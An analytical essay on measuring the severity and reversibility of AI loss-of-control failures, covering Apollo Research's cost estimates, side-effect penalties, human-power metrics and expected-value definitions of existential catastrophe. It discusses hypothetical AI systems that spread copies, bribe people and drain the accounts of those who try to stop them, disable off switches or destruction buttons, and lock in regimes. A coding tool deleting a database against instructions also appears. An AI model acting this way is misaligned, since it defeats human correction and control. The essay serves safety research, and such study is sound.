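*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., Apollo Research, 2025) estimates the cost of a hypothetical failure in which an AI security system locks administrators out of American hospitals, ports and other infrastructure. Nationwide damage would cost $25.4 trillion on the scale of Hurricane Maria and $1.28 trillion on the scale of the milder Hurricane Sandy, and the paper averages the two to get $13.3 trillion. This is one of the paper's twelve estimates. The paper sorts losses of control into three degrees to give policymakers a clearer vocabulary.

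The researchers searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning passages that explain in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Of these, 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic impact.

One proposal was to place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. Persistence doesn't include how hard it is to repair the damage, just as stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall doesn't involve standing the fallen ones back up.

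Economic impact is used as a proxy for both how much harm a disaster does and how hard that harm is to interrupt. The researchers argue that a disaster usually costs more if it hurts more people or hurts them more severely, citing studies of pandemics, wars and hurricanes. They also argue that harm that is harder to interrupt usually lasts longer, and cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. Economic estimates are also standardised and easy to find.

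Because the estimates differ so much in size, the researchers put them on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A recovery cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The scores below come from applying this formula to the cost estimates.

| Scenario | Estimate | What the estimate counts | Score |
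|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of an AI steal from financial systems | $3 billion | Money stolen | 64.3 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion | A year of extra medical costs in the US | 66.5 |
| AIs black out parts of the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | Value of electricity not delivered | 83.8 |
| Military AIs set off a US–China conflict | $5.5 trillion | Lost world output, without direct war costs | 86.4 |
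| A security AI paralyses US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Hurricane damage scaled up to the whole US | 89.0 |
| AI-assisted terrorists release bioweapons | $14.4 trillion | Economic cost of COVID-19 | 89.3 |
| People shut down an AI-run economy | $16.7 trillion | A 15% fall in world output | 89.7 |
| An AI releases a far deadlier virus | $120 trillion | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity, at $50,000 each | 95.5 |
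| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of the value of lives and of world wealth | Just under 100 |

A failure that costs less than about $1.4 billion is a Deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Stix and colleagues use the term for incidents that already happen, such as a coding tool deleting a company's database against instructions, and argue that these should not count as loss of control. Bounded loss of control does great damage and can be contained, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and does the most severe harm possible, as extinction would. Eight of the twelve scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict.

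The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country. It counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if the losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The threshold was $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues chose the highest threshold, so they would classify an AI failure that did $500 million of damage to a power grid as a Deviation, although the 2011 assessment would count it as a national-level event.

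In its summary, Apollo Research calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp". The boundaries are inexact, and the upper one is only illustrative because no published dollar figure for existential catastrophe was found. The taxonomy is probably still precise enough to distinguish a deleted database from a national emergency.

### One estimate for both axes

A more serious problem with the plot is that Stix and colleagues gave each scenario the same number for severity and persistence. They say the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to price persistence separately, and they believe the two are nearly equivalent for these twelve scenarios. But using one number twice puts every scenario on the diagonal, so the second axis adds no information. An outage that costs $10 billion in one day and a fault that costs $10 million a day for 1,000 days would both score 67.8 on each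 axis, even though an emergency planner would need to respond to them very differently.

The scenarios give reason to doubt that severity and persistence are nearly equivalent. In the theft scenario, the AI spreads copies of itself, bribes people to approve its work, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. That sounds extremely hard to interrupt, yet the scenario has the lowest persistence score of the twelve because its $3 billion estimate is the smallest. The email assistant scores slightly higher. It does its damage so gradually that people take years to notice, but its developers could presumably switch it off in an afternoon.

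None of the twelve figures is a recovery cost either. They measure damage in stolen money, undelivered electricity and lost output, and repairing it can cost much more or much less. If the banks could reverse every theft, restoring the balances would cost far less than $3 billion, but no amount of money could bring back the people who died in a blackout. The definition of Strict loss of control adds to the confusion by requiring that society could never recover, although the researchers had excluded repair from persistence.

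The selection of scenarios also favours failures that are easy to price. Stix and colleagues note that extinction may be overrepresented for this reason, and that they left out some scenarios because the uncertainty was too large for a meaningful estimate. They also considered human disempowerment, in which people lose the power to shape their own future, too uncertain to cover. However, one of the four extinction scenarios is about permanent disempowerment, and it got the extinction price because its author considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment. The comfortable regime among the seven cases would probably have been left out because it does no economic damage to estimate, even though no amount of money would remove it.

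The researchers suggest that future work score severity by how badly each person's health or wellbeing suffers. That might improve the measure of severity, but persistence would still need its own estimate. The natural estimate of persistence is the cost of interrupting the harm, and the cost of repair would be a third number.

### Published weights

Restoring the baseline for the published weights means making the file secret again. The recovery cost is infinite, because even if the developer paid every known holder to delete the file, it could never confirm that no copies remained.

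Courts have dealt with a similar problem in disputes over trade secrets. In *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corporation* (2009), the Second Circuit held that misusing a trade secret does not always cause irreparable harm. Some judges had inferred that it does from the court's earlier remark that a trade secret, "once lost, is lost forever". In this case, a maker of New York subway brakes had probably misused another company's designs. A rival that only wants to sell brakes has its own reason to keep the designs confidential, and damages can often cover the owner's lost sales. The court thought a presumption of irreparable harm might be justified where the rival was likely to spread the secret further.

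By that reasoning, money may compensate for the harm when a company steals a model's weights and keeps them to itself, but probably not when it posts them online. But the brake case concerned only the owner's loss, and the people most endangered by a published model may have no connection with its developer.

Limiting the harm can be much cheaper than restoring secrecy. If the model is dangerous mainly because it can exploit flaws in one widely used program, engineers might fix those flaws for a few million dollars. The copies would still exist but could do much less damage. If the model helps people design viruses, the defence might include vaccines and better screening of DNA orders, which would cost far more and might not work. An assessor should report the cost of limiting harm separately and revise it as people find new uses for the model.

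Insurance could put a price on the release of a model's weights. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, a 2023 paper, proposes that developers be liable for foreseeable catastrophes to which a release contributes, and that their insurance cover this liability. The rule would apply whether the developer published the weights, leaked them by accident or lost them to a thief. If outside evaluators found no feasible path to catastrophe, the cover would cost nothing. The premium would be finite because it would reflect the harm that might follow, not the cost of making the weights secret again. But a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would cost $14.4 trillion, 720 times the $20 billion that insurers could feasibly cover.

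### Extinction

Stix and colleagues assign extinction a figure of $543.5 trillion, the average of two numbers. One is the legal scholar Richard Posner's estimate of $600 trillion, which values each life at $50,000. The other is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, although a house or a share is worth nothing once there are no people. The average must represent something other than recovery cost, which is infinite for extinction because nobody would be left to pay for repairs.

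Posner's total implies 12 billion lives at $50,000 each. Valuing the eight billion people alive today at the same amount gives $400 trillion, and valuing them at $5 million each gives $40,000 trillion. The choice of a value per life can therefore change the price of extinction a hundredfold, but the recovery cost is infinite either way.

A finite price also puts extinction on the same scale as disasters that people survive. The collapse, at $500 trillion, scores 99.7 on Apollo Research's scale, and extinction, at the $550 trillion placeholder, scores 100. A survivable disaster can even be priced above extinction if an assessor raises the value of a life without updating the placeholder. At $5 million each, the pandemic's 800 million deaths are priced at $4,000 trillion, more than seven times the figure for extinction, though over seven billion people would survive and could rebuild.

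## The share of earlier options that can still be reached

An assessor can also grade a failure by how many of the options people had before it are still open to them. This measure doesn't require estimating repair costs or putting a price on a human life, so it can cover losses that have no market value, such as the loss of a file's secrecy.

Researchers defined the measure precisely in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer decides what earns reward and often leaves something out. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room loses no reward by breaking a vase in its path. Researchers call such damage a side effect, and they wanted a general penalty for side effects so that designers would not have to list every object a robot might break.

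### States and reachability

A state is a complete description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, such as the position of every object in a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable state y is from state x:

R(x, y) = the highest average of γᴺ that any way of acting can achieve

N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is the discount factor, which is above 0 and at most 1. In a world without chance, the reachability of y from x is γ raised to the length of the shortest route, or 0 if there is no route.

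The discount factor, γ, serves the same purpose here as the assessor's horizon does for recovery time. If each step is a year and γ is 0.99, a state three years away has a reachability of 0.97, and a state 500 years away has a reachability of 0.007. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the reachability of the state 500 years away to 0.95. When γ is exactly 1, the time needed to reach a state has no effect, and reachability is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching it.

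The simplest way to score an action is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state:

unreachability = 1 − R(current state, baseline state)

But every action with no way back gets the maximum score of 1, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. Once an agent has broken eggs to make an omelette, the score gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. The same problem follows from Sunstein's point that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because a state describes everything.

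Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the reachability of all n states, not just the baseline:

relative reachability = (1/n) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

For each state s, the formula measures how much less reachable s is than it would be from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero, so gains don't cancel losses. The penalty is the average of these losses across all states. Breaking a hundred vases now scores higher than breaking one, because it rules out more states. The designer multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. With a suitable weight, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it.

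### Which baseline

The researchers tried three baselines in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. One room was a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish to a customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

An inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Using it removes this motive, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But it created a different problem in a room where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt.

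The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is then penalized for a change only once and gains nothing by undoing it. But this baseline depends on what "doing nothing" means. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so an AI driver could spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because a crash would be worse.

In another test, the shortest path to the goal permanently stuck a box in a corner, while a slightly longer path left it movable. Plain unreachability failed with all three baselines because both paths made the exact starting state unreachable. With relative reachability, the agent took the safer path every time. When relative reachability was combined with the step-by-step baseline, the agent avoided the bad behaviour in all three rooms.

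The inaction baseline seems better than the step-by-step one for grading a catastrophe. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so a step-by-step comparison gives the agent no reason to close the door. The same problem would arise with the published weights, one of the seven cases. A day after their release, the copies are part of the default, so an assessor who compared only from that day on would record no loss.

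### Goals in place of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, ask how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of extra goals, each with its own reward:

penalty = Σ |best result after the action − best result after doing nothing|

The sum runs over the extra goals. The researchers divide it by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so that the units of reward don't matter.

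The extra goals can be random. In the experiments, each one assigned every state a random value between 0 and 1, and just five were enough to discourage the agent from trapping the crate in the corner. The likely reason is that an action that ruins the prospects for one goal tends to ruin them for many others. This is the most encouraging result for measuring options without a full list of what people value, although the experiments used only very small rooms.

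The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch can do more than one that people have shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch. Attainable utility with some planning ahead passed all five tests, while relative reachability in its original form failed two, including the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues attribute this result to the step-by-step baseline and the counting of gains, and expect that relative reachability would also pass with those changes. Counting gains as damage would make less sense when grading a failure after the event, because a gain such as a new vaccine increases what people can do and requires no recovery.

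The future-tasks method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for staying able to reach a randomly chosen future state, but only to the extent that it could have reached that state after doing nothing. If the agent would need n steps to reach it and an inactive agent would need m, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. In a world without chance, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

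Tests of the future-tasks method used rooms where the agent had to collect coins, which then vanished, and where boxes blocked the way. Because picking up a coin had already made the starting state unreachable, a reward for reversibility didn't stop the agent from trapping boxes. It trapped every one, as did an agent with no extra reward. An agent using the exact future-tasks calculation trapped neither box in a room with two. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using a small neural network to approximate it trapped about one box per attempt.

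*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to learn irreversibility from observation, by finding a function that gives higher values to states that tend to come later. Breaking a hundred vases raised the value about a hundred times as much as breaking one. The agent acted at random, because a skilled agent can reverse the usual order of states. In a pottery restorer's workshop, for example, the intact vases come last. The function therefore measures what is irreversible for an agent without skill, and a repair that only experts can make would look impossible.

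*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses attainable utility, but it lets any scoring function replace the values of the extra goals and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs. This guarantees a limit on how often bad outcomes happen in the long run. The guarantee is useful for failures that recur, like deleted databases, but less reassuring for a failure that can happen only once.

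All these methods measure what the machine can do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure what people can do instead, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from axioms. They define a person's power, in bits, as

power = log₂ Σ C²

where C is the discounted probability that the person would attain a given goal if they pursued it, and the sum runs over all the goals a person might have. Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has one bit of power, and someone who can choose among ten has 3.3 bits. Squaring rewards reliability. A person who can only choose which of two coins to toss, with a different outcome on each of the four faces, has zero bits. The probabilities also allow for mistakes and for how other people behave,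 so an option that exists on paper but that nobody could carry out adds little. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves tests to later work.

### The same loss in more detail

Each of these scores depends on how someone divides the world into states. Suppose a room has ten possible states, all weighted equally. In one it displays a vase, and in the other nine it is an office, a bedroom and so on. Breaking the vase makes one state unreachable, which gives a relative reachability score of 0.1. Signing a permanent contract that reserves the room for the vase makes the other nine unreachable, which gives a score of 0.9.

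Now suppose the assessor notes that the vase could stand on any of 11 shelves and records the display as 11 states, making 20 states in total. Breaking the vase removes 11 of them and scores 11/20, or 0.55. The contract removes 9 and scores 0.45. Breaking the vase, previously the lesser loss, now scores as the greater one, although only the way of counting states has changed.

Switching to another formula doesn't help. In the table, attainable utility is calculated with random goals, as the average percentage fall in the best attainable result, and human power is calculated with one goal per state. The figures are for a case where people can reach every remaining state with certainty and without delay.

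| Measure of loss | Breaking the vase, 10 states | Signing the contract, 10 states | Breaking the vase, 20 states | Signing the contract, 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Attainable utility | 1.0% | 45% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Human power | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 1.15 bits | 0.86 bits |

The order reverses in every row. (With n reachable states and random values between 0 and 1, the best value averages n/(n + 1), which gives the second row.)

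One remedy is to weight the states. If the eleven shelf positions share the weight of the original display state, breaking the vase scores 0.1 again. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback, since people care much more about reaching some states than others. But someone then has to judge that all the shelf positions together matter as much as one office, and more information about the room won't settle that.

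Heitzig and Potham warn in a footnote to their 2025 paper that goals defined as single states would not behave well when the model of the world becomes more detailed. They define a goal as a set of states instead, so "the vase is on display" can stay a single goal however many shelves there are. This moves the problem to the list of goals, because an assessor could still add eleven goals about shelves. In the 2026 paper, they warn that a convenient choice of detail or goals could lead to wishful thinking.

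### Counting the options

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to compare how much freedom of choice different sets of options give. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave only one possible ranking, by the number of options. As van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, sets them out, the axioms are:

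- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** Any two sets with a single option give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- **Strict monotonicity.** Two options give more freedom than either one alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

If the ranking is also transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C), these force it to go by the number of options. For example, the pairs {a, b} and {c, d} must tie, whatever the options are. On their own, a and c tie, so adding b to both makes {a, b} tie with {b, c}. Likewise, b and d tie, so adding c to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} then ties with {c, d}. And because {a, b} beats {b}, adding c to both makes {a, b, c} beat {b, c}. Repeating these steps shows that sets of equal size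 always tie and that a larger set always beats a smaller one.

Pattanaik and Xu saw the result as a reason to drop the independence axiom. Having only a train gives as much freedom as having only a blue car. Independence implies that this remains true when a red car is added to each, so a train and a red car give as much freedom as a blue car and a red car. That seems wrong, because the two cars are nearly the same option. In later work, they sorted options into groups of similar ones and counted the groups. This would solve the problem of the shelves if everyone agreed that the eleven positions are similar. But it ignores degrees of similarity, so a blue train and a red bus would offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

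Van Hees tried to include degrees of difference and ran into contradictions. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece of one to four weeks, and a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the closest one already available. The sets {1} and {4} offer equal freedom. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so after adding it, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. Two weeks is one week from the nearest option in both sets, so adding it keeps the order the same, and {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But by the same reasoning, adding two weeks before three gives the opposite result. Van Hees found similar contradictions for other ways of measuring the distance between an option and a set.

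Measuring only the variety of options isn't enough either. Some economists have proposed ranking sets of options by how different their two most dissimilar options are. Van Hees points out that, under this ranking, people allowed to express only the two most extreme political opinions would have as much freedom of speech as people who could also express everything in between.

A second objection to counting options is that they differ in value. By a simple count, a town that loses its hospital and gains another car wash has as many amenities as before. According to van Hees, the economist Amartya Sen attributed this kind of odd result to the neglect of people's preferences. Romero-Medina still counts options, but only those that a reasonable person might choose. Van Hees accepts that preferences affect how valuable freedom is, but argues that they should not affect the measure of how much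 freedom there is. Someone assessing a catastrophe mostly wants to know the value, so Sen's view seems more relevant here.

### What it is worth to wait

Options can be valuable for their own sake, as Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, describes the standard liberal view. They can also be valuable because people may find out later which one they need. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits can leave this out when a choice is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value:

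quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning

Suppose a company could deploy an AI system that it could never withdraw. Deployment yields 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 120 with probability 0.4. Waiting a year multiplies both payoffs by 0.9, and never deploying yields nothing.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
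| Wait a year, learn nothing, deploy | 0.9 × 12 | 10.8 |
| Wait a year, learn the outcome, deploy only if it is good | 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 | 54 |

The quasi-option value is 54 − 10.8 = 43.2, the expected loss the company avoids by learning in time (0.9 × 0.4 × 120). A company that checked only whether deployment had a positive expected value would deploy for an expected gain of 12 and forgo an expected gain of 54.

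The tests don't have to be very good to justify the wait. If a year of testing has probability r of settling the question and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 10.8 + 43.2r, which is more than 12 when r is above about 3%.

Most of this value depends on the company being unable to reverse the deployment. If it could withdraw a bad system and limit the loss to 10, deploying now would be worth 56, slightly more than waiting. The company's calculation would be the same if it could never withdraw the system but other people bore 110 of the 120 loss. A company that counts only its own losses can therefore have good reason to skip a delay that would be well worth it for society as a whole.

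Waiting helps only if the company can get the information without deploying the system. If the first-critical-try argument is right, people can't learn how a system behaves when it is able to take over until they let it reach that point, so another year of testing would look more like the row in which the company learns nothing. Someone who expects smaller failures to be informative would put r well above 3%. Waiting can also close off options, for example if a less careful rival deploys first.

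Heitzig and Potham get a similar result without assigning any penalty. An AI system designed to preserve human power would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible act, since obeying at once takes away the person's chance to correct a mistake. In their example, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the system acts on the first order, the person's chance of getting what they want is 0.89 after discounting for delay. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because the extra questions cause delays and mistakes.

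### From a room to a society

A society has many people, so the assessor has to decide whose options count. Relative reachability and attainable utility count the agent's. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these methods, describes a loophole in rules meant to stop an agent from gaining power, which is that the agent can build a second agent whose power the rules don't count. The agent's options are also the wrong ones to count when measuring a catastrophe, because an AI that seizes every power station in a country can still do everything it could do before.

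Counting people's options requires a way to add them up. With a simple total, a dictator's gains could make up for everyone else's losses. Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to the people with the least power:

power of a group = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

A higher ξ protects the least powerful more. If ξ = 1 and two people have one bit each, and one of them loses that bit, no gain for the other can bring the group's power back to where it was.

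The formula's total also falls with each additional person. A hundred people with one bit each have a combined power of −5.64 bits. If ten of them die and the assessor stops counting them, the figure rises to −5.49, which wrongly suggests that the deaths increased the group's power. If the assessor keeps counting the dead, at zero bits each, the figure falls to −5.78, so an assessor using the formula for a pandemic would have to do this. Heitzig and Potham expect problems about who counts when the measure covers very large groups.

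Someone also has to list the states, and the list has to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument against counting every change in the arrangement of matter instead. If an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, the planets could be in noticeably different positions in a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Different people would write different lists, and a government assessing its own failure would have an interest in one that made the loss look small.

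Most people would be glad to lose some options. Destroying the last stocks of a deadly virus is irreversible, and a plain count records it as a loss. Publishing the model's weights, by contrast, could raise a measure of total power. It ends every future in which the file stays secret, but it also gives thousands of people new things they can do with the model, some of them terrible.

Romero-Medina's test would exclude options that no reasonable person would choose. That still requires a judgement about what is reasonable, and terrorists use options it would exclude. Heitzig and Potham look further ahead. Access to a weapon increases its owner's power now, but if the owner is likely to use it, the victims lose power later, and the long-term total includes both effects. This approach needs no list of forbidden options and seems better for the published weights. It would still miss suffering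 that left victims able to do as much as before.

### The comfortable regime

The comfortable regime had a recovery time of zero when the indicator was output, so it is a good test of whether counting options works better. Suppose there are ten possible political systems, one of which is the regime, and 1,000 ways for a person to live, each a combination of work, home and pastimes. The regime permanently rules out the nine other systems but leaves all 1,000 ways of living open.

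| How the assessor lists the options | Options before | Options lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of a system and a way of living | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| The same, with the nine other systems grouped as "not the regime" | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Systems and ways of living as separate items | 1,010 | 9 | 0.9% |

All three lists show a loss that output figures don't. The assessor didn't have to single out political choice beforehand, only include it somewhere on the list. But the share lost ranges from under 1% to 90%, depending only on how the assessor wrote the list.

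Economic growth makes the separate list even more misleading. If the regime's wealth creates 500 new ways of living, the number of items rises from 1,010 to 1,501, and people's power by Heitzig and Potham's formula rises from 9.98 to 10.55 bits. Relative reachability avoids this problem because it compares the options one by one and ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues also object that gains can offset losses in an older measure called empowerment, which tracks how much control an agent has over its future overall. If the agent swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase that then broke, its empowerment might not change.

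Random goals might not help much here either. They worked well in small rooms because one loss usually damaged many abilities at once. The regime takes away political choice but leaves nearly everything else intact, so a random sample of everyday goals would probably miss the loss.

An AI built to maximise human power could even favour such a regime. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, people can do more with the AI's help than without it. The AI usually lets them pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable, but people living under an AI-backed regime might need that button more than any other option.

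The list of combinations seems the most defensible of the three, because a way of living can mean something different under another government. Even then, some of the nine lost systems may be tyrannies that no reasonable person would choose. If four of them are, leaving them out lowers the share lost from 90% to 83%. Quasi-option value is another reason to take the loss seriously, even if most people are content. They may discover in fifty years that the regime was a mistake, and they will then be unable to act on that knowledge.

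## Permanent loss of future value

A count of lost options ignores how good each option was. The fourth measure instead grades a failure by how much worse it makes the whole future. An assessor estimates expected future value with and without the failure, and compares the difference with what extinction would cost:

share lost = (value without the failure − value with it) ÷ (value without the failure − value after extinction)

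A failure that destroys as much future value as extinction scores 100%. The measure needs no cutoff for how long recovery may take, because a delay loses only the value that people miss while it lasts. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for 500 million years, after which the brightening Sun may make Earth uninhabitable. The 500-year dark age after the collapse, one of the seven cases, would then take up a millionth of the future. The expected loss from the 5% chance that industrial society never returns could be up to 50,000 times as large.

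### From potential to expected value

Older definitions of existential catastrophe refer to humanity's potential. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition, which covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013, Bostrom had specified "premature extinction", because humanity will eventually die out even if all goes well, and potential "for desirable future development". Ord's shorter definition omits extinction only because extinction also destroys humanity's potential.

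*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests such definitions on two imaginary regimes. One rules the Earth for thousands of years, with surveillance that makes rebellion impossible, until a supervolcano ruins farming and everyone dies. Most of the damage happened when the regime took power, and Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe then, while a definition based on extinction would place it at the eruption.

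The other regime leaves a slight chance of escape, so it is unclear whether the takeover counts under his definition. Excluding it would leave out the kind of event that people should try hardest to prevent. But if it counts and people later escape, a supposedly permanent loss has ended.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 10%. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 10. If the regime later closes the last way out, expected value falls to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape, it rises back to 100, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe. Under their definition, people can recover from an existential catastrophe, which the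 older wording ruled out.

### Greaves's inequality

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves works through the remaining choices, beginning with whether to count the value an event actually destroys or the value one should expect it to destroy. A world dictatorship that looks permanent but falls after ten years is an existential catastrophe only in the second sense.

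She thinks counting actual losses is a reasonable option, but nobody could be sure at the time whether a catastrophe had happened. It would also, oddly, attribute enormous losses to trivial acts. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the timing of later events, and so changes which people are born. If one of those people sets up a permanent dictatorship a century later, the help would count as having brought about the loss. Counting only the harm within the event itself, such as the deaths in a tsunami, would avoid this. But it would also exclude the central cases, because most of the loss from extinction or a permanent dictatorship occurs in the centuries afterwards.

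With expected value, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

E(V) is expected future value, and X is humanity going extinct immediately and painlessly. "Humanity" means intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. Because both sides are differences, adding the same amount to every value changes neither side, so nobody has to decide which future has a value of zero.

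The fraction α is the threshold that the loss of future value has to exceed. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague anyway. The comfortable regime removes half of future value, so it falls well short at 90%. It also doesn't qualify at 50%, because it only equals the threshold, but it would at 49%. When a case is this close to the threshold, the share of value lost is more informative than whether the case qualifies.

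### Secret lock-in

The inequality depends on what "given" means. Greaves starts from evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome, and adjusts them as if the event had happened. "Given" can't refer to how somebody's estimate changes after the event, because extinction would kill the assessor before the estimate fell. There are two ways to adjust the probabilities.

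Conditioning on an event keeps only the possibilities in which it happens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Given that the pavement is wet, for example, it has probably rained. Counterfactual imaging describes what would follow if someone made the event happen without changing its past. Wetting the pavement with a hose doesn't make it more likely that it rained.

Greaves shows the difference with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Suppose people then discover convincing evidence of the lock-in. Let a future in which the resistance wins be worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship be worth nothing.

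| | Chance that the regime is permanent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| On the public's evidence before the discovery | 10% | 90 |
| Conditioning on the discovery | 99% | 1 |
| Imaging on the discovery | 10% | 90 |

With conditioning, the discovery removes 99% of expected value and so counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it only informs people of one. With imaging, the discovery doesn't reduce expected value, because finding evidence of a lock-in doesn't cause one. Greaves considers the first result tolerable but prefers the second.

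The case also shows that a loss can be total while everyone outside the inner circle rationally expects to recover. If an outsider grades the event as "a dictatorship takes power", expected value drops from 100 to 90, a loss of 10%. Grading the same takeover as "a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove takes power" gives a loss of 100%. Both descriptions are true, but the outsider has no evidence favouring the second. A score on this measure may therefore be low only because the evidence of permanence is hidden.

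Objective chances, which are fixed by the world regardless of what anyone knows, would avoid that problem, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had them in mind. The objective chance of overthrowing the secretly permanent regime is close to zero from the start. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens always had a chance of 100%, and no event changes expected value. Greaves considers using the chances that appear in theories of larger-scale things, such as politics. President Kennedy used this kind of chance when he put the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. But it is unclear which theory should supply these chances, which is partly why she leans towards evidential probabilities.

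Evidential probabilities create a separate problem for past catastrophes. If a lock-in happened in 2010 and everyone knows it, the evidence in 2023 already includes the loss, so the inequality shows no further drop. Greaves proposes using the evidence from before the event instead. For a grade of reversibility, this means using a fixed baseline from just before the failure.

### Why "potential" comes to the same thing

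Greaves argues that lost potential should be understood as lost expected value. If humanity's potential were instead the best future still possible, it wouldn't fall at all under a dictatorship that was almost certain to last until extinction but had a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future would be as good as before, although nearly everything would probably be lost. Even extinction might leave this kind of potential intact, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle put everyone back together.

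Ord considers another reading, the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves objects that this leaves out the many catastrophes that are terrible because people won't act that well, such as a permanent dictatorship. The remaining option is to weigh each possible future by its probability, which gives plain expected value. By that standard, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape has lost 99% of the future's value. Greaves doesn't claim her argument is conclusive, but expected value seems right for grading failures, since an assessor who ignored probabilities could call almost anything recoverable.

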